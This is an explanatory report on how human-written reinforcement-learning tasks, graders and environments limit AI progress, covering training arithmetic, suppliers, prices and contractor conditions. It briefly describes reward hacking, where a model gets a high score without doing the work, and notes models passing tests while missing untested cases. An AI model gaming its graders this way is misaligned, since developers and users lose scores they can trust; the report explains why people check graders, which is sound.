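# How the need for human-written tasks, tests and environments limits automated AI progress

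## What people supply before a model can be trained on a task

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. In reinforcement learning (RL), one method of post-training, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that RL takes up a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models.

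Developers could train models on web text that already existed, but most tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) had to be created, and people still write or check many of them. After interviewing 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks, Barber and Denain of the research institute Epoch AI call making tasks and environments a key bottleneck for improving models. If models come to do more and more of the work of AI development, such as writing code and running experiments, the human work of writing and checking tasks could set the pace at which AI improves. Whether it does depends first on what that human work consists of.

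### One round of training on one task

A developer who wants to train a model to repair software might start with a repository, a folder that holds a program's source code and its change history. In this example, the repository contains a working calendar function and a test suite, a set of small programs that call each function and compare the result with the right answer. Someone adds a bug that makes the calendar function give the wrong weekday after 29 February, and three tests that used to pass now fail. The model has to find and fix the bug.

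Before any of this starts, people have already decided that bug repair is a skill worth training. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, mathematics and coding came first, and demand has since spread to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told them that AI developers favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

People also supply the environment, which is the software world the model acts in, including the files, applications and actions available to it. For the calendar bug, it consists of the repository at one moment in its history, an operating system, the libraries the program needs, and tools for reading and editing files and running commands. Builders often pack all this into a container, a sealed copy of a software setup that behaves the same on any machine. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*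 (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a rule for what the model can observe, and a reward. In the example, the state is the content of every file, an action is a command, and the observation is the command's output. The survey counts the reward as part of the environment, but Barber and Denain place scoring in the task, which is more convenient when one environment serves many tasks.

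Setting up an environment can be slow. *SWE-smith* (2025) estimates that collecting 11 bug-fixing tasks from the history of a single repository, Flask, a tool for building websites, took 38 hours of human labour. Someone had to match each fix to its version of the code, specify how to install and test each version, and run the tests several times. A program that plants new bugs took 23 minutes on the same repository, but that counts only the program's running time, and the repository must already install and run. Many repositories do not qualify. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a large collection of bug-fixing tasks, screened more than 1,000 and kept 77. Once a repository is in a working container, adding more bugs takes no further manual effort, according to *BugPilot* (2025).

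A task consists of a grader and an instruction to reach some goal in an environment. The instruction, or prompt, might describe a bug, such as a program showing the wrong weekday, as a user would report it. The writer has to mention everything the grader will check without revealing how to fix the bug.

The grader is whatever scores an attempt. For the calendar bug, it is the test suite, and an attempt succeeds if the three failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The program's developers wrote these tests years earlier to protect their own work, so nobody had to write a grader for this task. Planting bugs automatically therefore depends on tests that people have already written, and it works only in code that those tests cover. SWE-TRACE found that many planted bugs fell in code that no test exercised, which made them hard to validate, so it restricted planting to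 functions that the tests cover.

Most work outside programming comes with no test suite. A model usually grades a legal memo or a slide deck by applying a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer that has no single correct form. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (the answer contains exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others are principles, such as clear and engaging language. Models can write rubrics too, and Lambert prints the instructions that researchers give them. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that a model cannot reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes. He says it might get half of them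 right, and the resulting noise would ruin the training. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim, but the difficulty is real.

Before training starts, someone has to check that the task has a solution. If the task is to fix a planted bug, a solution is known to exist, because removing the bug solves it. For a task written from scratch, Barber and Denain describe a "blind solve", in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the answer. Someone also has to check the grader, because a model may find a way to get a high score without doing the work (reward hacking). Foody says Mercor runs the model ten times, scores the attempts, and has people and automated systems review whether the scores match the quality of the work.

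The training itself runs without human input. The model makes, say, 64 separate attempts at the calendar bug. In each attempt it opens and edits files, runs commands and then stops, and the grader records a 1 or a 0. The training software compares the scores and adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. It does this for many tasks at once. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts with 16 attempts each at every step. The software also reuses tasks, and Lambert puts the number of passes over a small set of problems in the hundreds or thousands. People still choose which tasks go into the mixture, in what proportions, and when to take one out.

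### Why difficulty must suit the model

That last decision matters because of the way the software turns scores into weight changes. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group's scores. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

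Suppose that 2 of the 64 attempts at the calendar bug succeed. The mean score, which is also the pass rate p, is 2/64, or 0.031. For scores of 0 and 1 the standard deviation equals √(p(1 − p)), here √(0.031 × 0.969) = 0.174. A success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, about +5.6, and a failure has (0 − 0.031)/0.174, about −0.18. Each of the two successes pulls on the weights 31 times as hard as each of the 62 failures, so a rare discovery counts for a lot. The same arithmetic at other pass rates gives:

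| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | +5.6 | −0.18 |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.6 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Under this method, the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves.

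If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.031, that chance is 40% for 16 attempts, 87% for 64 and 98% for 128. With p = 0.001, it is only about 6% even for 64 attempts. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that at a pass rate of 10%, nearly one in five groups of 16 contains no success.

Practitioners' rules of thumb follow from this. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody's ideal task is one the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16. Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. The minimum pass rates differ by a factor of ten, probably because developers differ in how many attempts they will pay for.

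A task does not stay suitable for long, because successful training raises the model's pass rate on it. At a pass rate of 95%, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain only successes. The DAPO team found that the share of fully solved prompts rose throughout training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. They therefore discarded any prompt whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and drew replacements until the batch was full. Adding this step to their other improvements raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Some developers retire tasks well before they are fully solved. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a cut-off of around 70%. The formula alone does not explain this cut-off, because the advantages at that pass rate are still +0.65 for a success and −1.5 for a failure. The likelier reason is that harder tasks offer more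 room for improvement.

A bug the model never fixes this week may become learnable after it has trained on easier ones, so one interviewee favoured a mixture of tasks, some that the model solves 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%. A developer therefore needs some tasks beyond the model's present ability, and has to keep adding harder ones as the model improves. Li and colleagues make the same point about fixed datasets in general, whose difficulty doesn't change as the model gets better.

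Some methods get more training out of a given stock of tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard prompts more attempts instead of discarding them, which raises n in the formula and so the chance of a first success. Under group-relative methods, a group of attempts that all fail yields no training signal, but this is not true of RL in general. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every success counts +1 and every failure −1. A group of 64 failures then still pushes the model away from what it tried. The paper proves that this raises the chance of a success in the next group, provided that small changes to the weights can affect that chance at all. Both methods postpone the need for new tasks when the existing ones are too hard, but they do little for a developer whose model has already mastered the whole stock.

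### Four inputs and two uses

People thus supply four things: tasks, tests (or other graders), environments, and curated data, which is existing material that they select and clean. These do not grow at the same rate. Barber and Denain write that a replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly holds just one. Curation can include rewriting problems so that a simple grader can check the answers. The DAPO team gathered 17,000 mathematics problems from the web and from competition sites, partly by hand. Because algebraic expressions are hard for a program to compare, the team had a model rewrite the questions so that each answer was a whole number. For example, a question whose answer was (a + √b)/c was changed so that the answer was a + b + c.

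Developers use the finished tasks mainly for training or measurement. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, has the same parts as a training set. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) lists SWE-bench, which tests models on real bug reports, under evaluation and SWE-Gym, built from similar repositories, under training. A task that every model fails is useless for group-relative training but quite useful in a benchmark, where it leaves room to measure later progress. A benchmark task also loses its value once a model has trained on it, since a high score may then reflect memory. An employee of one environment start-up estimated that there are 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks. A third, smaller use is imitation, in which the developer trains a model directly on successful attempts. One good attempt at a task is enough for this, so it suits work where good examples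 are easier to get than a reliable grader.

### From labelled examples to environments

What people supply has changed several times in a few years. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe ChatGPT followed, started from roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, most of them written by people. OpenAI then used people's preferences between pairs of answers to train a second model that scored the first, a stage that Lambert puts at about 100,000 prompts. By late 2024 the open model Tülu 3 was being trained on about a million instruction examples, mostly generated by other models, and its developers added a short stage of RL on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The market for human work had already shifted around the start of 2024, by Foody's account, from crowdsourced labelling to lawyers, doctors, bankers and software engineers who write tasks and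 rubrics. This work was first for research assistants that search the web and then, in 2025, for replicas of whole workplaces. In one of Mercor's legal environments, lawyers from large firms outline a case they worked on, down to the emails and the file sizes. Models help to fill in the documents, and the lawyers write the questions and the scoring criteria. Foody expects the next tasks to be ones that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

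## Who writes the tasks, how many, and at what cost

The lawyers who write Mercor's legal tasks work on contract for a supplier. Other tasks come from AI developers' own staff, start-ups that specialise in building environments, and software companies whose products the models have to operate.

### The suppliers

AI developers do some of this work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of it in-house. This avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps a developer's training priorities secret. It also suits subjects such as AI research, where the developer's own staff are the experts. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team and processes contractors' work on a private platform called Feather. xAI has advertised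 for "AI tutors" since it launched.

The best-known outside suppliers are firms that hire experts on contract, such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake. According to Kourabi and Patel, most of them started out in recruitment or AI-run job interviews and found that supplying experts to AI developers paid better. They used to sell mainly labelled data and now sell environments as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main attraction is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire. Scale AI once led this market. In June 2025 it sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14.3 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and several of Meta's rivals then stopped using it so that Meta wouldn't learn what data they wanted. Scale's head of product for reinforcement learning (RL) environments told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement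 Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL accounted for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

Specialist environment builders are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some copy websites and office software, because a real online shop would detect and block bots if a developer sent a thousand simultaneous attempts through its checkout. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls this copying very labour-intensive. Other builders specialise in coding environments, where the scarce material is private source code. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their repositories. The distinction between builders and contracting firms is also becoming less clear.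 Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder that Foody had personally backed, in July 2026.

Software companies know their own products' interfaces and odd cases better than anyone. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think it likely, but don't know, that these partners help build environments or tasks. Other companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over an automated shopping tool. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to copy them.

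### Prices

Most of what is publicly known about prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. They spoke to nine people by call and received written answers from nine more. Four others checked the findings but did not contribute any. Barber and Denain relied on anonymous accounts rather than a survey of contracts, and some of the figures come from one person. The website price in the table comes from Kourabi and Patel.

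| Purchase | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 | several interviewees |
| One unusually complex software task | $20,000 | one founder, who called it rare |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | published estimate |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee |
| Supply contract | $300,000–$500,000 | one researcher at a newer developer |
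| Supply contract, per quarter | $1 million or more | one founder |

Copies of websites are a minor expense. A developer buys each one once and reuses it for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds, and even 500 at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million. Tasks cost more in total, because a developer needs many of them and has to replace them as the model improves. A single task usually costs less than the computing used to train a model on it, which Mechanize, an environment builder, estimates at roughly $2,400.

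The price of a task depends largely on how long the expert takes. In his talk at Sequoia Capital, Foody said that ten hours at $150 an hour cost $1,500, and that Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. He put Mercor's prices at $50 to $10,000 per task. He expects tasks to grow to 100 hours. At $150 an hour, one blind solve of a task that long would cost $15,000, more than Mercor's most expensive task today. Foody says that some of Mercor's tasks already take a person up to a month, so either those experts earn much less than $150 an hour or nobody works through the whole task by hand before Mercor sells it.

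Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Buyers pay the premium to keep rivals from training on the same material. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes reports of Chinese developers buying the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic had bought, because those were known to work. Reselling a dataset costs a supplier almost nothing. At micro1, another contracting firm, the gross margin on data sold to several customers is 80–90%, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. ChinaTalk adds that suppliers have reason to sell quickly, since an environment loses value once ordinary models can do what it teaches.

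### From a lawyer's outline to a finished rubric

To build Mercor's legal environment, lawyers outline a real case and models help fill in its documents. The outline covers the whole data room, the collection of messages, emails and files that the legal team would have had. Mercor loads the finished documents into copies of Google's office applications.

The lawyer next writes the task. In Foody's example, the model has to work out how the maximum total liability of one fictional company, Sterling Oil Tankers International, compares with that of another, Cooper Jefferies Energy, under an oil and petroleum act. The facts are spread across the data room. The lawyer then writes a rubric that lists what an accurate answer must contain, in terms that a model cannot satisfy without doing the analysis. An AI assistant also helps at this stage by letting the expert question a model's attempt and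 find where it went wrong, which Foody says makes experts a lot more efficient. The last step is Mercor's usual check of the scores on trial attempts.

In Foody's account, people still choose a realistic case, decide what to ask and define a good answer, while models produce most of the material. He allows some exceptions. In cyber defence, one model can attack a system while another defends it, so the outcome determines the score and people are needed mainly to make the setting realistic. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one writes.

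Some contractors describe a more manual process. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 also published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). In what Mercor calls "world-building", teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers receive email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and role-play as a real team. Each team produces a hundred or more documents about one piece of business, such as a fictional mining company's plan to build data centres. One contractor recalled spending 16-hour days writing them. A second team then used the files to write requests that the model failed to fulfil, along with new rubrics and reference answers. The two accounts may describe different projects, or the same kind of project before and after models took over the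 drafting.

Mercor also appears to use models heavily. The company says it spends three times as much on inference (running models) as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The salary figure excludes contractors, who cost far more than the salaried staff.

### How much work, and how much money

Foody said that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, and that some leading AI developers "might buy" 50,000 tasks a month. Both figures come from a company that sells this data. At 40 hours a week, 2.5 million hours is the work of about 4,800 full-time people over the quarter, a small workforce for a company that claims to be the main supplier of this data to the leading developers.

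The 50,000 tasks are harder to reconcile with the accounts. Foody mentioned $2,000 as a price customers pay for legal tasks. At that price, one customer would pay $100 million a month for 50,000 tasks. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's revenue from all customers at $614 million for the first half of 2026, or about $102 million a month. So either most tasks sell for much less than $2,000, or orders of 50,000 are rare.

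The same documents attribute about 91% of that revenue, some $560 million, to companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. This is probably the best public figure for what AI developers pay one supplier, though it covers evaluation and other data as well as training tasks. Mercor's own headline figure of $2 billion a year is a run rate, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It also counts everything customers pay, including the share that goes to contractors, which is 60–70% according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

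No leading developer seems to have published its total spending on human data, but suppliers' sales give a rough idea. TechCrunch's report put Handshake's run rate above $1 billion and micro1's at $500 million, and Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge's was close to $1 billion. Adding Mercor's brings the total to about $4.5 billion a year. This leaves out in-house teams, Scale, Turing and the small builders, and includes some customers that are not AI developers. Some of the money comes from China. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, again without a separate figure for environments.

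Spending on environments alone is even less certain. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, if none of it went on the environments themselves. There seems to be no published figure for what Anthropic actually spent, though a later description of its buying is consistent with a large budget. Four months after the report, Kourabi and Patel described the company as an aggressive buyer that worked with more than a dozen environment builders and was often a new builder's first customer. They thought it wanted many competing suppliers to push prices down, and that OpenAI bought from fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall.

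Even generous estimates are much lower than the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, about four times the combined run rate of the four suppliers above. Some people in the industry expect the gap to narrow. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell datasets and would profit from more spending on them, predicts in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that developers will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years.

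### Why checking is harder than hiring

If developers can afford more tasks, something other than money must limit the supply, and Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly blamed quality control. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. Another said this difficulty was what limited their own company's revenue. A researcher complained that many suppliers use a model to hastily build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

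Evidence from the labour market supports the first founder. Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants, according to the news site Bianet. Many professionals are also short of other work. Dzieza reports that job postings on Handshake's careers site fell by more than 16% in a year while applications per job rose by 26%. Some specialists may still be scarce, and Mercor has advertised up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist. But the largest sums were offered to people who run the work. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Mercor tried to recruit micro1's employees with signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million.

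Contractors' accounts help explain why quality is hard to maintain. Pay varies widely. Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, found rates of up to $150 an hour for poets and up to $45 for a video editor. Some of the people she interviewed liked the work, including a lawyer and a laid-off motoring journalist who said that criticising a model's articles had improved his own writing.

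Others described work that could stop at any time. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer he calls Katya, had been on a well-paid rubric project for two days when Mercor paused it, then cancelled it a few days later. A later project paid her $8 an hour less for harder work. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that requirements grew over the course of a project while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, reports that Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at lower rates. Bianet interviewed a communications expert who found her project through a talent broker. The client cut the time for each task, and she lost pay for tasks that ran over. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks, while the project's workforce tripled.

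Suppliers monitor this work closely. Mercor requires contractors to use Insightful, software that records what they do on their computers, and may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Suppliers say they need such software to bill accurately and to stop contractors from using AI, which would defeat the purpose of paying for human judgement. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring, according to Bianet.

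Tight time limits can encourage the behaviour that the monitoring is meant to prevent. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who wrote requests meant to make a model fail. When her time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off Insightful, the monitoring software, and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her request so that they could not answer it. She then had another chatbot make the text look human. Mercor has admitted to Bindley that it caught some contractors using AI. A test run would show whether such a request is hard for the model, but not whether it resembles anything a shop manager would ask, and the developer pays an expert for that realism.

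Time pressure can also distort the suppliers' records. A television writer told Dzieza that he read instructions with the timer off and worked unpaid past the limit, because he feared being removed from the project. His recorded hours understated how long the tasks took, so a manager who relied on them would set the next limit too low. Neither Dzieza nor Bianet measured the quality of the finished tasks, so the size of these effects is unknown.

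Secrecy is another difficulty. Contractors usually know the customer only as "the client", and many have to guess what their work is for, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a good task-writer needs to know how people actually use these tools.

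## The view that expert task-writing sets the pace

If good tasks are slow to produce, that may hold back AI progress as a whole. Mechanize, which builds environments, calls experts' knowledge the bottleneck to further progress. Brendan Foody of Mercor argues that only people can measure what the best models cannot yet do. Both companies sell what they say is scarce, but researchers with no tasks to sell made related arguments earlier.

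### Two early versions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that people who forecast AI progress looked mostly at computing power and algorithms and gave too little thought to environments. Researchers had repeatedly picked a game that seemed to demand general intelligence, such as chess, Go or StarCraft, and ended up with a program that could play only that game. Ngo used the term "easy paths hypothesis" for the idea that many environments would push a model towards general intelligence. Under his "hard paths hypothesis", few would, and people would have to discover which features of an environment matter and then build them. He found the hard paths hypothesis plausible enough to expect slower progress. He also argued that human evolution doesn't show that suitable environments are easy to find, because only intelligent beings can ask the question, and they will always find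 that their own environment was good enough, however rare such environments are.

Other researchers replied that the lack of a simulator had never held back work on Go, and that plenty of existing games remained unsolved. Ngo conceded that his claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, was also evidence against his claim, because it had learned a wide range of skills just by predicting text.

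The bottleneck was already visible in robotics. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, describe how engineers train robots in simulation. The engineers mostly leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their effort on "environment shaping", choosing what the robot senses, how it commands its motors, what earns a reward, and where each attempt starts and ends. To measure the effect of these choices, the researchers took three standard simulated robots, undid one choice at a time and trained them again. A humanoid scored 7,554 with every choice in place, 67 when it had to command raw motor forces, and 0 when it received the simulator's entire raw state instead of selected measurements. Some of the engineers' choices were bad, and a robot hand did more than three times better when the researchers replaced its varied goals with a single goal.

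They also asked GPT-4 to do the engineers' work. When it redesigned only the reward, only the observations or only the actions, the trained robot scored between 0.97 and 0.99, about the same as with the human design. When GPT-4 designed the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.20, and when it had to design all three, it produced no working code. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can automate. But it shows why the work was hard for people too, because a good choice of reward depends on what the robot can observe.

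### Knowledge that experts have not written down

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, made this argument about language models in *Sweatshop data is over*. They wrote that early chatbots needed only simple labels and examples, which workers produced in bulk for a few dollars an hour. Models have since mastered the basics and now struggle with longer work, such as managing a large software project. To teach this, developers need people who do it well, because those people use much of what they know without having written it down. An infrastructure engineer, for example, has to build systems that keep running when one part fails, resist attack and cope with a sudden rise in traffic. Rewarding a model for passing simple tests does little to teach it these skills.

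Mechanize wants such people full-time for months, rather than as short-term contractors. This may explain why a founder told Barber and Denain that experts are easy to find, while Mechanize calls them the bottleneck. Many professionals will answer an advertisement for hourly work, but probably far fewer will leave their careers to design tasks.

Besiroglu and his co-authors compare two older systems to illustrate the importance of training material. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and GPT-3 learned from text. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The researchers warn that developers could repeat AlphaGo Zero's narrowness if they enlarge their models without improving the environments. The comparison is good evidence that broad training material matters. It is weaker evidence for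 expert task-writing, because the more general system learned from a cheap, broad collection of text that hardly anyone had written for training, while the narrower one learned in a purpose-built environment.

A defender of the view could reply that developers have already used the web's text, and that it lacks what models now need. Reed (2026) makes this point in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that for most jobs, the web holds descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of somebody doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. He compares training on text about other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

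Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion among its staff, gives a small example of what an expert can add. Ege Erdil, one of the founders, describes a common fault when a model builds a pop-up window with a text box. If a user drags the mouse to select the text and lets go just outside the window, the model's code treats this as a click outside the window, closes it and loses the text. Programmers rarely write a test for this, so a model can score full marks without handling it. Erdil says that having models simulate users doesn't solve the problem either, because they all tend to do the same few things, whereas real users behave unpredictably.

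This kind of work is slow. Reed reports that, by Mechanize's account, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate an engineer completes about 50 environments a year.

### Why expensive computing should justify expensive tasks

In August 2025 Mechanize added an economic argument. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, reason roughly as follows:

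1. Training needs both computing and good tasks, and a developer cannot make up for a severe shortage of one by buying more of the other. Economists call such inputs complements.
2. Developers spend a lot of computing on each task, and the amount is rising because models' attempts are getting longer.
3. A poor task wastes the computing that the developer spends on it.
4. As computing per task rises, developers should therefore spend proportionally more on making each task good.

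Their estimate of the computing cost is a short sum:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task per run

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 per task

A token is a word or part of a word. The $15 is what xAI then charged customers for a million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a developer that uses its chips for training can't also use them to sell output. The 64 attempts match the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In Mechanize's experience, attempts at the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found that the length was growing fivefold a year, which gives 500,000 a year later. Erdil and colleagues assumed five uses, spread over research and final training runs, and called this conservative. With the shorter attempts of 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480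 over five uses.

An invented example shows why this could justify a high price. Suppose a task costs $100, half of such tasks are faulty, and the developer discovers a fault only after spending $2,400 on computing to train on that task. For each working task, the developer then spends $200 on two tasks and $4,800 on computing, or $5,000 in all. A task that was sure to work would need only $2,400 of computing, so it would be worth up to $2,600. If computing cost only $100 per task, it would be worth no more than $300. The argument therefore depends heavily on the computing cost, which is disputed.

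Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, agreed that spending on an environment could reasonably approach the cost of training on it. But he guessed that training on a hard software task cost between $10 and $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. The commenter jsd pointed out that Mechanize assumed 64 attempts in each of five uses, or 320 in total, which is well within Greenblatt's range. The two sides therefore disagreed about the cost of each attempt, which was $7.50 in Mechanize's estimate. jsd added that 500,000 tokens was not especially high, since attempts at hard software tasks often use millions.

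Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many smaller tasks, and that most environments do not need huge amounts of reasoning. He also thought that prices charged to customers could easily be three times what the computing costs the developer, though he accepted that the gap was smaller for the hardest software tasks. Dividing Mechanize's price by three brings the total down to $800, which is within his range. Whether to divide depends on how scarce the developer's chips are, since a company that turns customers away for lack of chips loses the full price, while one with idle chips loses much less.

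Foody has since described a training run that offers a rough check. In his talk at Sequoia Capital, he said Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 of its tasks using about $500,000 of computing, or about $280 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

| Estimate | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, attempts of 100,000 tokens | $480 over five uses |
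| Erdil and colleagues, attempts of 500,000 tokens | $2,400 over five uses |
| The same, at a third of the customer price | $800 over five uses |
| Greenblatt, hard software tasks | $10–$1,000 |
| Mercor's run on GLM 4.7 | about $280 in one run |

Mercor's figure for a single run is a little over half of Mechanize's $480, so the original estimate looks high but not absurd. A leading developer's model may well cost more to run than GLM 4.7.

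Even if the higher figure is right, the argument shows only that developers should be willing to pay for good tasks. For task-writing to set the pace, good tasks must also be hard to get at any reasonable price. Greenblatt partly supports this, although he doubts that better environments will push progress above its present trend. He expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for RL, because they can order more chips from an established industry but cannot quickly expand the supply of good environments.

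### Mechanize's forecast a year later

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would prefer quality to quantity and spend "a few thousand dollars per task" when training their main models. Prices in 2026 reached that level only at the upper end. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported $200 to $2,000, though Mercor charges up to $10,000. Expensive experts could still push prices up. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a task that takes five hours to write costs $2,000 before the supplier's margin.

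Greenblatt had thought the forecast for the average environment was at least ten times too high. If a typical task costs $600, near the middle of the interviewees' range on a logarithmic scale, a forecast of $3,000 was five times too high. But the interviewees described tasks that developers buy. Including the tasks that software generates for almost nothing would lower the average and support Greenblatt's estimate.

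Mechanize's staff now describe a different market from the one its founders predicted. Stephen Yang, a senior engineer, says that developers want cheaper training tasks in very large quantities and pay more for tasks they use to evaluate models. A model learns little from each task in RL, so a developer needs many. Erdil adds that a training run typically uses a task only a couple of times, because too much repetition makes the model worse at new tasks. Developers run a trusted evaluation task on hundreds of unreleased versions of a model, so its computing cost is high and a better task is worth paying for.

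The complements argument still holds after this change, but it leads to a different conclusion. A developer can match growing computing power with better tasks or with more of them. Premise 4 assumed better tasks, but developers seem to have chosen more tasks for training. This weakens the claim that a few specialists who spend months on each project set the pace, though large numbers of ordinary tasks still need writers and checkers.

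### Why a model might be unable to mark its own work

Foody's argument for relying on people is about the quality of scoring, not prices. Training works only if the scores reliably separate good attempts from bad ones. A program can check answers in mathematics, but most professional work needs a rubric, and a model usually cannot detect its own mistakes. The criteria must therefore come from someone or something more able than the model, and for the best model in the world only people qualify. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that this was true "almost definitionally".

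Besides cyber defence and models that learn from stronger ones, Foody makes exceptions for mathematics and some code. These exceptions are large. A developer that trails the leaders can have a stronger model write its tasks, so by his account the shortage of human judgement mainly affects the leaders. Much of AI research is also coding, one of the areas where he thinks people matter least.

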